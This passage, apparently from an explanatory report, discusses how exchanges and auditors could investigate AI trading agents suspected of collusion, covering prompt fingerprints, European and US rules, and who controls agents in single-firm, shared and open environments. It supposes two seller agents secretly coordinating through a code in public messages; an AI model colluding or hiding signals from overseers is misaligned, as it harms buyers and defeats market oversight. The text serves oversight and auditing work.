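The operator of a suspected agent therefore holds most of the evidence against it. If an exchange cannot get a copy of the full prompt with each order, it could ask for a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt instead. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the trading strategy, but it lets an auditor who later demands the prompt detect any alteration. Neither a fingerprint nor a copy would reveal a tip that the operator kept out of the prompt.

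Rules for human-written algorithms cover part of this. Ren and colleagues note that European investment firms must test trading algorithms before using them and keep records of their activity. The European Securities and Markets Authority also holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others. In the United States, the banking guidance on models, which took effect in April 2026, does not cover AI agents.

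How much an auditor can obtain depends on who runs the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations that accept common rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can log everything and withhold any feed. Robinhood is close to this position with its ready-made agents, although OpenAI and Anthropic hold the models. It has much less control over agents that customers run elsewhere and connect to their accounts.

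When several firms share a marketplace, each can withhold information only from its own agents. Suppose a buyer's firm suspects that two sellers are using a code. It may have their public messages, but the replay test also requires the receiving seller's prompts, which contain that seller's costs and strategy. Even an honest seller has good reason to refuse to share them. The marketplace can solve this by making prompt records a condition of entry and giving a neutral auditor access to them, if it sets this rule before a dispute begins.

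In an open environment, no one can impose such a condition. Reid and colleagues write that controls there depend on public infrastructure and collective action. On a public blockchain, for example, an investigator can see every trade a wallet makes, but has no right to see the agent's prompt and cannot withhold the data feed that may have led to the trade.
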